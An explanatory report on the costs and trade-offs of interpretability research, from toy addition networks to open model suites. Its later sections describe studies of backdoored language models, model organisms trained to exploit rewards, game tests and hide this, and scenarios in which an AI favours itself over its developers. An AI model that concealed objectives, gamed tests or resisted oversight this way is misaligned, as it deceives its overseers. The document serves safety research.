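Training a network with N weights on D tokens, counting repeats, takes about 6ND operations. For each token, the network multiplies each weight by an activation and adds the result to a sum, which is two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight: two to pass the error back to the previous layer and two to compute the weight's gradient. This estimate leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparing positions in attention.

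Nanda and colleagues trained their addition network on about 3,830 pairs of numbers for 40,000 epochs. Each pair takes up three tokens, so the network processed about 4.6 × 10⁸ tokens. The network has 227,000 weights, so training took about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations.

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained a much larger model, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. By the rule, this took about 1.2 × 10²² operations, 20 million times as many as the addition network. Training used 33,500 GPU-hours on A100s, a type of data-centre GPU, so each GPU performed about 10¹⁴ operations per second. That is roughly a third of an A100's maximum speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, which suggests that the rule is about right. OpenAI has not published the figures for GPT-4, but the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 2 × 10²⁵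 operations, more than 1,000 times as many as the Pythia model.

Biderman and colleagues estimated in 2023 that training with 25 seeds would cost about $10 million. Training one copy of each of their eight model sizes took 136,070 GPU-hours, so if the estimate covers 25 copies of each size, it implies a price of about $3 per GPU-hour. The costs below use that price and are rough, since prices and chips have changed.

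| Model | Tokens processed | Operations | Time on A100s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition network | 4.6 × 10⁸ | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 7 minutes | $0.33 |
| Pythia-70M | 3 × 10¹¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 510 hours | $1,500 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 × 10¹¹ | 1.2 × 10²² | 33,500 hours | $100,000 |

The seven-minute estimate assumes a fixed delay of 10 milliseconds at each training step. At the speed of the Pythia run, one A100 would finish training the addition network in six seconds, but the network is too small to use the chip fully, so the training time depends mainly on that delay.

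Mistakes also cost more to fix in larger models. After training the whole Pythia suite, its developers retrained every model to correct some small inconsistencies, such as a learning-rate schedule that differed between model sizes. This brought the total to 544,280 GPU-hours, or about $1.6 million at the same price. Someone who finds a mistake in the addition network can fix it and retrain the network within minutes.

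### The cost of studying a free model

Anyone can download Pythia-6.9B without training it, but studying it may still take a lot of compute, depending on the method. Suppose a researcher ablates an attention head and runs the model on 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each. Running the model without training it takes only two operations per weight per token, so the experiment takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, roughly twice as many as training the addition network.

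Sparse autoencoders take much more compute because researchers have to train them. Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. An autoencoder with a dictionary of 131,072 features would have about 1.07 billion weights in its two matrices. Training one for each layer on 8 billion tokens would take about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations, and running Pythia to produce the activations would add about 10²⁰. The total is about 14% of the compute used to train Pythia-6.9B itself. This is only one example, but it shows that thoroughly analyzing a freely available model can take far more compute than training thousands of toy models.

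### Does every run learn the same thing?

Biderman and colleagues decided against training several copies of each Pythia model with different seeds because they considered it prohibitively expensive to do rigorously. With 25 seeds, even Pythia-70M would cost about $38,000, compared with about $8 for the addition network.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai and colleagues used low-compute training runs to test whether networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. In their main task, the network receives two of the 120 permutations of five objects and has to name the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other. They trained a network with one hidden layer using 50 different seeds, and the resulting networks consistently grokked, as the addition networks had.

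On their account, the network assigns a matrix ρ to each permutation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation:

ρ(a) ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

It then scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. If c is correct, c⁻¹ undoes the combined effect of a and b, so ρ(abc⁻¹) is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For addition on a circle, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the rotation algorithm is a special case.

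Mathematicians know every basic set of matrices that works for a given group. These sets, called irreducible representations, play the same part as the frequencies in addition. For permutations of five objects there are six, apart from a trivial one that assigns the number 1 to everything. The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used two of them:

- The sign representation assigns +1 to permutations that an even number of swaps can produce, and −1 to the rest. By itself it can rule out only half of the answers.
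- The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Its trace is the number of objects that stay in place, minus one.

The correct answer leaves all five objects in place, so its standard trace is 4. An answer that is wrong by one swap leaves three in place and has a trace of 2. If both representations count equally, adding the sign gives 5 for the correct answer and 1 for that wrong one. The best wrong answer is now a different one, which scores 2, so the correct answer's lead grows from 2 to 3.

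The network learned the sign representation after around 250 epochs and the standard representation only after around 50,000. The two representations together explained 84.8% of the variance in its scores, and removing the rest left the loss unchanged.

Networks with other seeds, architectures and groups also followed the general method, but they differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguish strong universality, in which all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which models share underlying principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. They found compelling evidence for the weak version and against the strong one. Later researchers disputed their account of the algorithm, and the evidence that all networks share a method depends on that account. Even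 if that account is wrong, the variation between seeds is evidence against strong universality.

The number of seeds determines how confident anyone can be that a mechanism always appears. If it appears in all n networks, then with 95% confidence the share of networks without it is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five networks this upper limit is 45%, and for 50 it is 6%. Nanda and colleagues found the rotation algorithm in their main network and in four others trained with different random seeds. Those five runs alone do not rule out the possibility that 40% of networks learn something else.

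### Small differences, sweeps and checkpoints

Repeated runs also help researchers detect small differences. If two architectures differ in accuracy by half the standard deviation between seeds, a researcher needs about 64 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the difference is twice the standard deviation, about six runs of each are enough.

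In *Physics of Language Models, Part 4.1* (2025), Allen-Zhu argues that synthetic tasks reveal differences between architectures that are hard to see in small pretraining runs on real text. A task that isolates one ability could produce a large difference where an average over ordinary text produces a small one. But an architecture that does better on that task might not be better at language overall, so researchers still need to check the result in a larger model.

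Cheap runs also allow sweeps, in which researchers vary a setting over many values. Zhong and colleagues found the boundary between the Clock and the Pizza by sweeping the strength of attention. A sweep over ten values for each of two settings, with ten seeds per combination, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost about $330 for the addition network. Nobody could analyze 1,000 networks by hand, so a large sweep is most useful once researchers have a metric that distinguishes the mechanisms, such as distance irrelevance for the Clock and the Pizza.

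Finally, researchers can save a small network as often as they like. The addition network is less than one megabyte, so checkpoints from all 40,000 epochs of its training would fit on an ordinary laptop. The Pythia suite has 154 checkpoints per model, which is many for language models of their size. They are frequent at the very beginning of training, but from step 1,000 on they are 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, apart. A circuit that formed and disappeared between two checkpoints would not appear in either.

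### Paying more for readable circuits

In these examples researchers save compute by making the model small, but they can also spend extra compute to make a model easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers from scratch on Python code with nearly all of their weights set to zero. They started with all weights in use and gradually allowed fewer, keeping only the largest in each matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections for a researcher to follow.

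Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a program, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform well with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. At the same pretraining loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense one.

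The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron in an early layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

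Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long lists, because more text dilutes the average. It failed on them, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the description of the circuit is correct, and some evidence that dense models solve the task in a similar way.

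Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both for training and for use. Pythia-70M, a dense model, costs $1,500 to train (see the table), so a sparse model of equal ability would cost $150,000 to $1.5 million. A sparse model comparable to GPT-4 would need between 2 × 10²⁷ and 2 × 10²⁸ operations to train. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to reach the frontier, and they have had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

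The researchers suggest building a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and looking for the same patterns in frontier models. They also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark changed the dense model's prediction as expected. A similar change on a second task had a weaker effect, and they call these results preliminary.

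Even in the sparse models, Gao and colleagues spent roughly a day of a researcher's time on each of the three circuits they worked out by hand, and they had picked circuits that looked simple. If a day of research costs $500, working out one circuit costs more than training the 1,000 addition networks in the sweep. For small models, researchers' time can easily be the largest expense, so extra training may be worth paying for if it saves some of that time.

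### AI systems that read and write weights

AI systems might do part of this work instead. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported in an online post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can identify what some small networks do from their weights alone. It can also write a new network's weights in a single reply, without training or running the network. Its network for a version of the computer game Breakout scored 517, while a network of the same architecture trained by reinforcement learning scored 25. That comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage, because other researchers have reached far higher scores with better-tuned training.

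*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-day project at the Alan Turing Institute to repeat these experiments. In three attempts, Astra's Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. To check that Astra had not memorised a network, the researchers also asked for networks for a mirrored and an upside-down version of the game, and these scored 515 on average.

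The written networks look very different from trained ones. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in the original Breakout network are nonzero, and its neurons act as on/off switches. Goworek and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra to turn one of these networks back into a Python program, and each model wrote a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Claude took about six minutes. Astra had evidently devised a strategy and translated it into weights, much as Tracr compiles a program.

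Recognising handwritten digits is harder to write as a program. Astra's networks for this task were right only 50% of the time, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same design and 82% for a simple comparison with the average image of each digit. AI systems could supply more varied networks with known mechanisms for testing interpretability methods, but so far only for tasks that a short program can solve. Goworek and colleagues add that nobody has shown how relevant such networks are to trained ones.

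Reading weights has similar limits. Astra and Claude named the right game for all four original game-playing networks in each of three attempts, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. However, each weight in the first layer corresponds to a particular square of the board, so a person can see much the same thing in a simple picture of that layer. Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three other games. Astra recovered the layout of the board but mostly missed the rules. For example, it identified Whac-A-Mole but described the player as hitting a mole by stepping on it.

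In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained networks on the contents of a game console's memory to remove the clue that a board gives. Claude Opus 5.5 still named the game correctly in 14 of 20 attempts. But when asked which language each of three small language models had been trained on, it answered "English" all 15 times, although one had been trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Latin letters. Kundu had trained the models and knew the answers, so the guessing was easy to detect. Someone who tested only the English model would have counted five correct answers out of five. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, another 2026 test, similarly describes weight reading as "local arithmetic plus priors".

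Goworek and colleagues also tested whether AI systems could find a hidden problem in a language model. They trained models with 190 million parameters from scratch and taught some of them to produce gibberish after a secret keyword. They then gave Astra the weights of a clean and a poisoned model as text. Astra identified the poisoned model in all ten attempts when the poison had been mixed in throughout training. When it had been added at the end, Astra succeeded in seven of ten, which could be luck. It never found the keyword or described what the poisoned model did.

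These attempts are cheap. Kundu's 193 runs cost $83.38 in total, about 43 cents each, slightly more than the estimated cost of training an addition network. Any savings would therefore be in researchers' time, not training costs. Goworek and colleagues point out that having a frontier model write a small network may well cost more than training it.

Ordinary training can also be the better way to repair a model. Takehi and colleagues had Astra edit 131,072 weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeats itself until it runs out of space. They reported that the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) used gradient descent to find other edits, including one of 4,096 weights that took nine minutes on one A100. Under that paper's settings, a larger edit of 139,750 weights raised the score from 16.0% to 46.8%, while Astra's edit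 reached 18.6%. With its lengthy reasoning switched off, the unedited model scored 41.0%, and neither edit improved on that.

A higher score also doesn't show that the AI system understood the fault. Kundu gave Claude the same task, and it raised the score from 6.7% to between 51% and 58%. Astra had removed a direction associated with the loops from two middle layers, whereas Claude changed the output, partly by making word choice more random. The added randomness alone raised the score to about 21%. A researcher would still have to analyse the model to learn why it repeats itself.

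*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several AI systems on 42 tasks of this kind. The best could read small networks and write working game or control policies without running them. They could not yet repair language models reliably or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one, so a researcher who relies on them may spend a day on an edit that cannot work.

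## Options between a toy and a frontier model

Researchers who find toy models too unrealistic can use models that are closer to frontier models. They can download a model whose developers published its training data, so they know what it was trained on. They can pretrain several models of a few billion parameters on datasets that differ in one respect, then trace a difference between the models back to the data. They can also fine-tune a capable model to have a hidden behaviour, so they know one thing that the model does. In all three cases, they don't know the mechanism in advance.

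### Open suites

A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, and fully open if its developers also publish the training data and code. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, is fully open. Biderman and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a public collection of English text. They trained a second set of the same sizes on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. Within each set, every model was trained on the same text in the same order. A tool included with Pythia reconstructs the batch for each training step, so researchers can list exactly what text a checkpoint was trained on. Searching the Pile is less accurate, because it has 334 billion tokens and the models were trained on only 300 billion.

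From this record, Biderman and colleagues found that after 65,000 steps, or 45% of training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on tasks whose key terms were more common in the training text. Smaller models largely lacked this correlation throughout training, so someone who studied only a small model would have missed it.

Pythia is now a weak stand-in for a deployed model. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* left out the sizes below 410 million parameters because they performed poorly, and the suite contains only base models, which lack the later training that would turn them into assistants. Newer suites cover that training too. The Allen Institute for AI's 2025 announcement *Olmo 3* presents a family of models together with the stages of their development. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used Olmo 3 checkpoints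 from three stages of pretraining, the first of which lasted 1.4 million steps. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists versions of the 32-billion-parameter model saved after training on example answers and after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Researchers can therefore check at which stage a mechanism appears. According to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter base model comes within a few points of strong open-weight models in mathematics and coding.

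Ai2's newest suite is made up of small models. *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, describes five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, meant for people with modest compute who study how models learn. Other developers have released larger or more complicated models. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a mixture-of-experts model that uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token, with checkpoints from every major training stage, including reinforcement learning. The K2 Horizon family includes a 375-billion-parameter model, also released with its data and intermediate checkpoints, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (September 2026). Fully open models therefore no longer have to be small, although few people have the hardware to run the largest K2 Horizon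 model.

### From an output back to the training text

Ai2 also built a tool for searching the training data of its models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, match a model's output to trillions of training tokens. The tool relies on a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find a phrase, a computer can repeatedly halve the sorted list, which takes only about 42 steps for four trillion positions. Barez and colleagues describe the procedure:

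1. Split the model's output into tokens.
2. From the start of each word, find the longest run of tokens that occurs word for word in the training data.
3. Adjust the ends of these runs so that they don't cut words in half.
4. Discard every run that lies inside a longer one.

In their example, a model wrote a short biography of the singer Celine Dion. The tool finds "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" and several other pieces of the biography in the training data. Like any corpus search, this shows that the model was trained on those words, but it doesn't show that the model needed them to write the biography.

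A missing match is even less informative. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below another method, where the score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the true source. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that many documents share.

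### Knowledge without control

Open data let researchers see what a model was trained on but not change it, so comparing datasets still means training new models. Pythia already provides one such comparison, with a second set of models trained on data from which near-duplicates were removed. Biderman and colleagues found that removing them had no clear benefit for performance. Researchers interested in the effect of legal documents or poetry would still have to train their own models.

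As a compromise, researchers can return to a saved checkpoint and repeat only the rest of the training with altered text. To study gender bias, Biderman and colleagues changed most masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the last 7% or 21% of the training data and retrained the models on that part. The models' measured bias on a targeted benchmark fell. At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, repeating the last 7% for the model with 6.9 billion parameters would cost about $7,000, instead of $100,000 for the full run.

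This saving limits the experiment. The models had already been trained on at least 79% of the original text, so the result shows that late training can change a bias but provides little evidence about how the bias formed.

The Pico framework is for people who want to control the whole training process. It consists of two software libraries, one for training small language models and one for analysing how they learn (Diehl Martinez, Africa et al., 2025, *Language Model Research*). Ordinary checkpoints contain the weights, but Pico's training library can also save the activations, the gradients and the batch of text that produced them, so researchers can see how the model was changing and in response to which text.

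Diehl Martinez and colleagues used it to examine ReLoRA, a training method that restricts each update to a few directions at a time to save compute. Their ReLoRA model did worse on a grammar test than a normally trained one. Its saved gradients were also unusually sensitive to small numerical errors and varied a lot between layers. The researchers hypothesize that these gradient problems caused the worse performance. They could test that by changing the method and training again, but not by studying a downloaded model.

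They also trained four baseline models, with 11 to 570 million parameters, on 250 billion tokens each. The largest took 7,465 A100-hours (19 days on the 16 GPUs they used), or about $22,000 at the same price. Its performance is close to that of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, so although this option gives researchers full control of the data, the resulting model is much less capable than a deployed assistant.

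### Leaving a topic out of pretraining

Some groups have trained larger models from scratch to get the same control. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving a dangerous subject out of a model's pretraining data keeps the model from learning it when someone later trains it on that subject. The subject was biology that serves as a harmless proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They pretrained several models from scratch with Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter architecture, on 550 billion tokens each.

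Their filter has two stages. The first keeps any document with fewer than two suspicious terms from a keyword list, which covers more than 90% of the text. In the second, a small classifier selects which of the other documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. They made up the lost tokens by repeating some of the remaining text, so that all models trained for equally long.

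They compared the filtered models with a baseline trained on unfiltered data and with copies of that baseline that had gone through circuit breaking. Circuit breaking is a form of further training that scrambles the activations dangerous text produces. All of the models did about equally well on general knowledge.

It was harder to test whether the filtered models lacked this knowledge than to train them without it. The standard test is multiple choice with four options, and always choosing the longest answer gets 46% correct. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models scored below the baseline, but circuit breaking lowered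 scores further.

The methods differed much more once the researchers trained the models further. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on some 300 million tokens about the forbidden subject, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards could withstand. Circuit breaking failed quickly, even under fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models learned nothing relevant from the same articles, so the other models can't have learned the answers from them. Circuit breaking must have hidden the knowledge without removing it.

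This is useful ground truth for interpretability. Researchers can test whether a method distinguishes missing knowledge from hidden knowledge by trying it on models that have the same architecture and are known to differ in this way. O'Brien and colleagues released the models partly for this purpose, and note that little research exists on what missing and hidden knowledge look like inside a network.

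Filtering removed facts but left the models able to use them, so the filtered models answered well when the prompt included a paper summary that contained the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this. Combining the two methods gave the best resistance to most attacks, though no model withstood fine-tuning together with a helpful prompt. The filter also removed a lot of harmless biology, so the comparison shows the effect of removing that material as well.

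### Varying what models read about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a disposition. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. A model trained on this text might learn that AI systems behave this way, and then do the same when a prompt describes it as an AI system.

They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. The unfiltered baseline started from a *Deep Ignorance* model, and another model was trained on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other. Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a newer chip than the A100, which comes to about $60,000 at $3 an hour.

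The test consisted of 4,174 situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as making a successor loyal to oneself instead of to its developers. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the questions based on articles. For the questions based on textbooks, Tice and colleagues wrote no documents, to see whether the effect would carry over. The base models chose the misaligned action this often:

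| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions, so the model had not just memorised the right choices. The increase from 45% to 51% is less certain because it disappeared on the textbook questions and Tice and colleagues could run only one seed per condition. Their error bars show the variation across eight prompt wordings, not between training runs.

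They then gave all four models the same training as assistants. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the baseline still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had been trained on the good examples. The model that had been trained on text about misaligned AI now did better than the baseline. The researchers suspect that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that was exposed to it early, but they have not tested this.

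The timing results matter most for anyone planning a similar experiment. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training worked almost as well as adding them throughout, with 15.2% misaligned choices after assistant training compared with 13.2%. That last 1% is a billion tokens and would cost roughly $100 to run if someone else supplied the model trained up to that point. Researchers can therefore study the effect of adding text cheaply by using an existing model, though studying the effect of removing text still takes a full training run.

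Both projects needed models large enough to answer questions about biology or about an AI system's choices, and toy language models are too small for that. But 6.9 billion parameters is still small, and Tice and colleagues say their models cannot carry out long tasks or use tools. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting on the choice. The researchers know which text caused a difference in behaviour, but they have not determined what that text changed inside the models.

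### Hidden behaviours in capable models

A model organism is cheaper to make and more capable because it starts from a model that someone else has pretrained. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in the reward used to train it, then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective tried to find it with auditing tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them succeeded.

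People who doubt toy models tend to find this kind of ground truth more convincing, because an organism has the size, the pretraining and the assistant training of the model it came from, and only the planted behaviour is artificial. Researchers can also agree more easily on whether a team has discovered that a model exploits its reward than on whether an autoencoder has found the right features. Safety researchers would also like to be able to look for problems in the next frontier model, and work on organisms involves the same task with a capable model. Some sceptics remain unconvinced, and Google DeepMind's team advises against most work on organisms too.

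Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. They started from Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, and planted 14 behaviours. One version flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by fine-tuning on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained each of these models not to confess, using two methods, the stricter of which also penalised examples of confessions, for a total of 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

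Fine-tuning at this scale is cheap. The document version used 40,000 documents. If they average 500 tokens, one pass takes at most 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which would cost about $70 at the speed and price of the Pythia run. This estimate excludes the cost of generating the documents and of the training against confessions.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. With only a chat interface, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool had a second model write many varied openings for the target to complete, which raised the rate to 58.0%. Interpretability tools did less well. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessions, they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stricter training, they made the agent slightly worse.

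Part of the problem was the agent. One of the models writes code that passes specific tests without solving the task. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent ignored this good clue and asked generic questions about puzzles. The same tool helped in another case, where the agent found a model's bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 attempts with the autoencoder and one of 16 without it. With two of the simpler tools based on prompting, it found the bias in 15. The scores therefore depend on the agent as well as the tool, and a stronger agent might get more out of the same tool.

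The answer key also omits quirks that Llama had before anyone fine-tuned it, so an agent that reports one of these gets no credit. As a result, the benchmark can show what a method missed, but it can't reliably measure how often the method raises a false alarm.

### Is the behaviour planted too shallowly?

Most model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a bad habit, learn it from thousands of texts on one subject. A model that develops a bad habit in ordinary training learns it from a small part of varied data. If the narrow training leaves traces that ordinary training doesn't, auditors may be learning to detect those traces instead of the habit itself.

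Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such marks in 33 organisms made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 samples of web text that had nothing to do with the planted subject. For each of the first five positions j in the text, they averaged the difference between the activations in the middle layer:

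δⱼ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

When the researchers translated these vectors into tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were related to the subject of the fine-tuning. This suggests that fine-tuning had changed more than how the model handles text on that subject. The researchers also added the vectors to the model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model that had learned false facts about baking wrote about a method for making cakes.

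In a test of how much the traces reveal, an agent based on GPT-5 used them, along with five questions to the models, to identify the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the traces managed 39%, even with 50 questions. The traces were still readable when the fine-tuned models were compared with the original base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, so an auditor would not need the version from just before the fine-tuning. Ordinary assistant training, however, left little or no trace. This last result most weakens the organisms' value as test cases, because assistant training is much closer to how a deployed model would acquire an unwanted habit.

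Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing "cakes" all the time. They tested this by replacing the part of the activations along δ with its value from before fine-tuning. The models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning text. Two of the three also got better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the constant signal had been hurting their predictions there.

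If this explanation is right, mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data should weaken the traces. Adding one ordinary text for every ten about the subject weakened them a lot, and with equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. The models also learned the planted facts less well, though the difference was small in two of the three. Training on fewer examples had the same drawback, and a method that suppresses the concept during fine-tuning helped little. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible while the model still learns what it should. They tested the mixtures only on false facts and on models with fewer than two billion parameters, and they can't rule out that other artefacts remain.

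The results from *AuditBench* are consistent with this. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the conversation versions on equal numbers of demonstrations and ordinary conversations, and these were harder to audit than the versions trained on documents, though the format of the data may also have contributed. They cite the work on traces and warn that their models may be easier to audit than models with natural faults. If so, the interpretability tools' poor results are more serious, because the tools struggled even on easy cases, and a tool that succeeds on these models may still fail on natural faults.

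Another remedy would be to instil the behaviour during pretraining. In one of Tice and colleagues' models, documents about aligned AI made up 1% of the text throughout training, so the resulting disposition should be less superficial. But making such a model organism requires a full training run, so researchers can't start from an already pretrained model such as Llama 3.3.

### The options compared

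The table compares the options. Costs are for making one model at $3 per GPU-hour and exclude the researchers' time and the analysis. The last column is a judgement. Weight-sparse transformers are left out because they can be trained on the data in almost any row, at a much higher cost.

| Option | Is the training data known? | Is the correct behaviour known? | Is the mechanism known? | What can researchers change? | Cost | How close to a deployed model? |
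|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled weights | There is none | Yes | Yes | The program | Almost nothing | Very far |
| Toy model, artificial task | Yes | Yes, for every input | No | Everything | Under $1 | Very far |
| Toy language model | Yes | Only in part | No | Everything | Less than the $1,500 for Pythia-70M | Far |
| Small model trained with Pico | Yes | Only in part | No | Everything | Up to $22,000 | Far |
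| Controlled pretraining, 6.9 billion parameters | Yes | Only in part, but a difference can be traced to the data | No | The data, a few times | $60,000 | Fairly far |
| Fully open suite | Yes | Only in part | No | The weights, and the data from a checkpoint on | Free to download | From far (Pythia) to close (K2 Horizon) |
| Fine-tuned model organism | Only the added part | Yes, for the planted behaviour | No | The planted behaviour | About $70 and up | Close, except for the planting |
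| Open-weight model | No | Only in part | No | The weights | Free to download | Close or identical |
| Closed frontier model, from outside | No | Only in part | No | The prompt | A fee per use | Identical |
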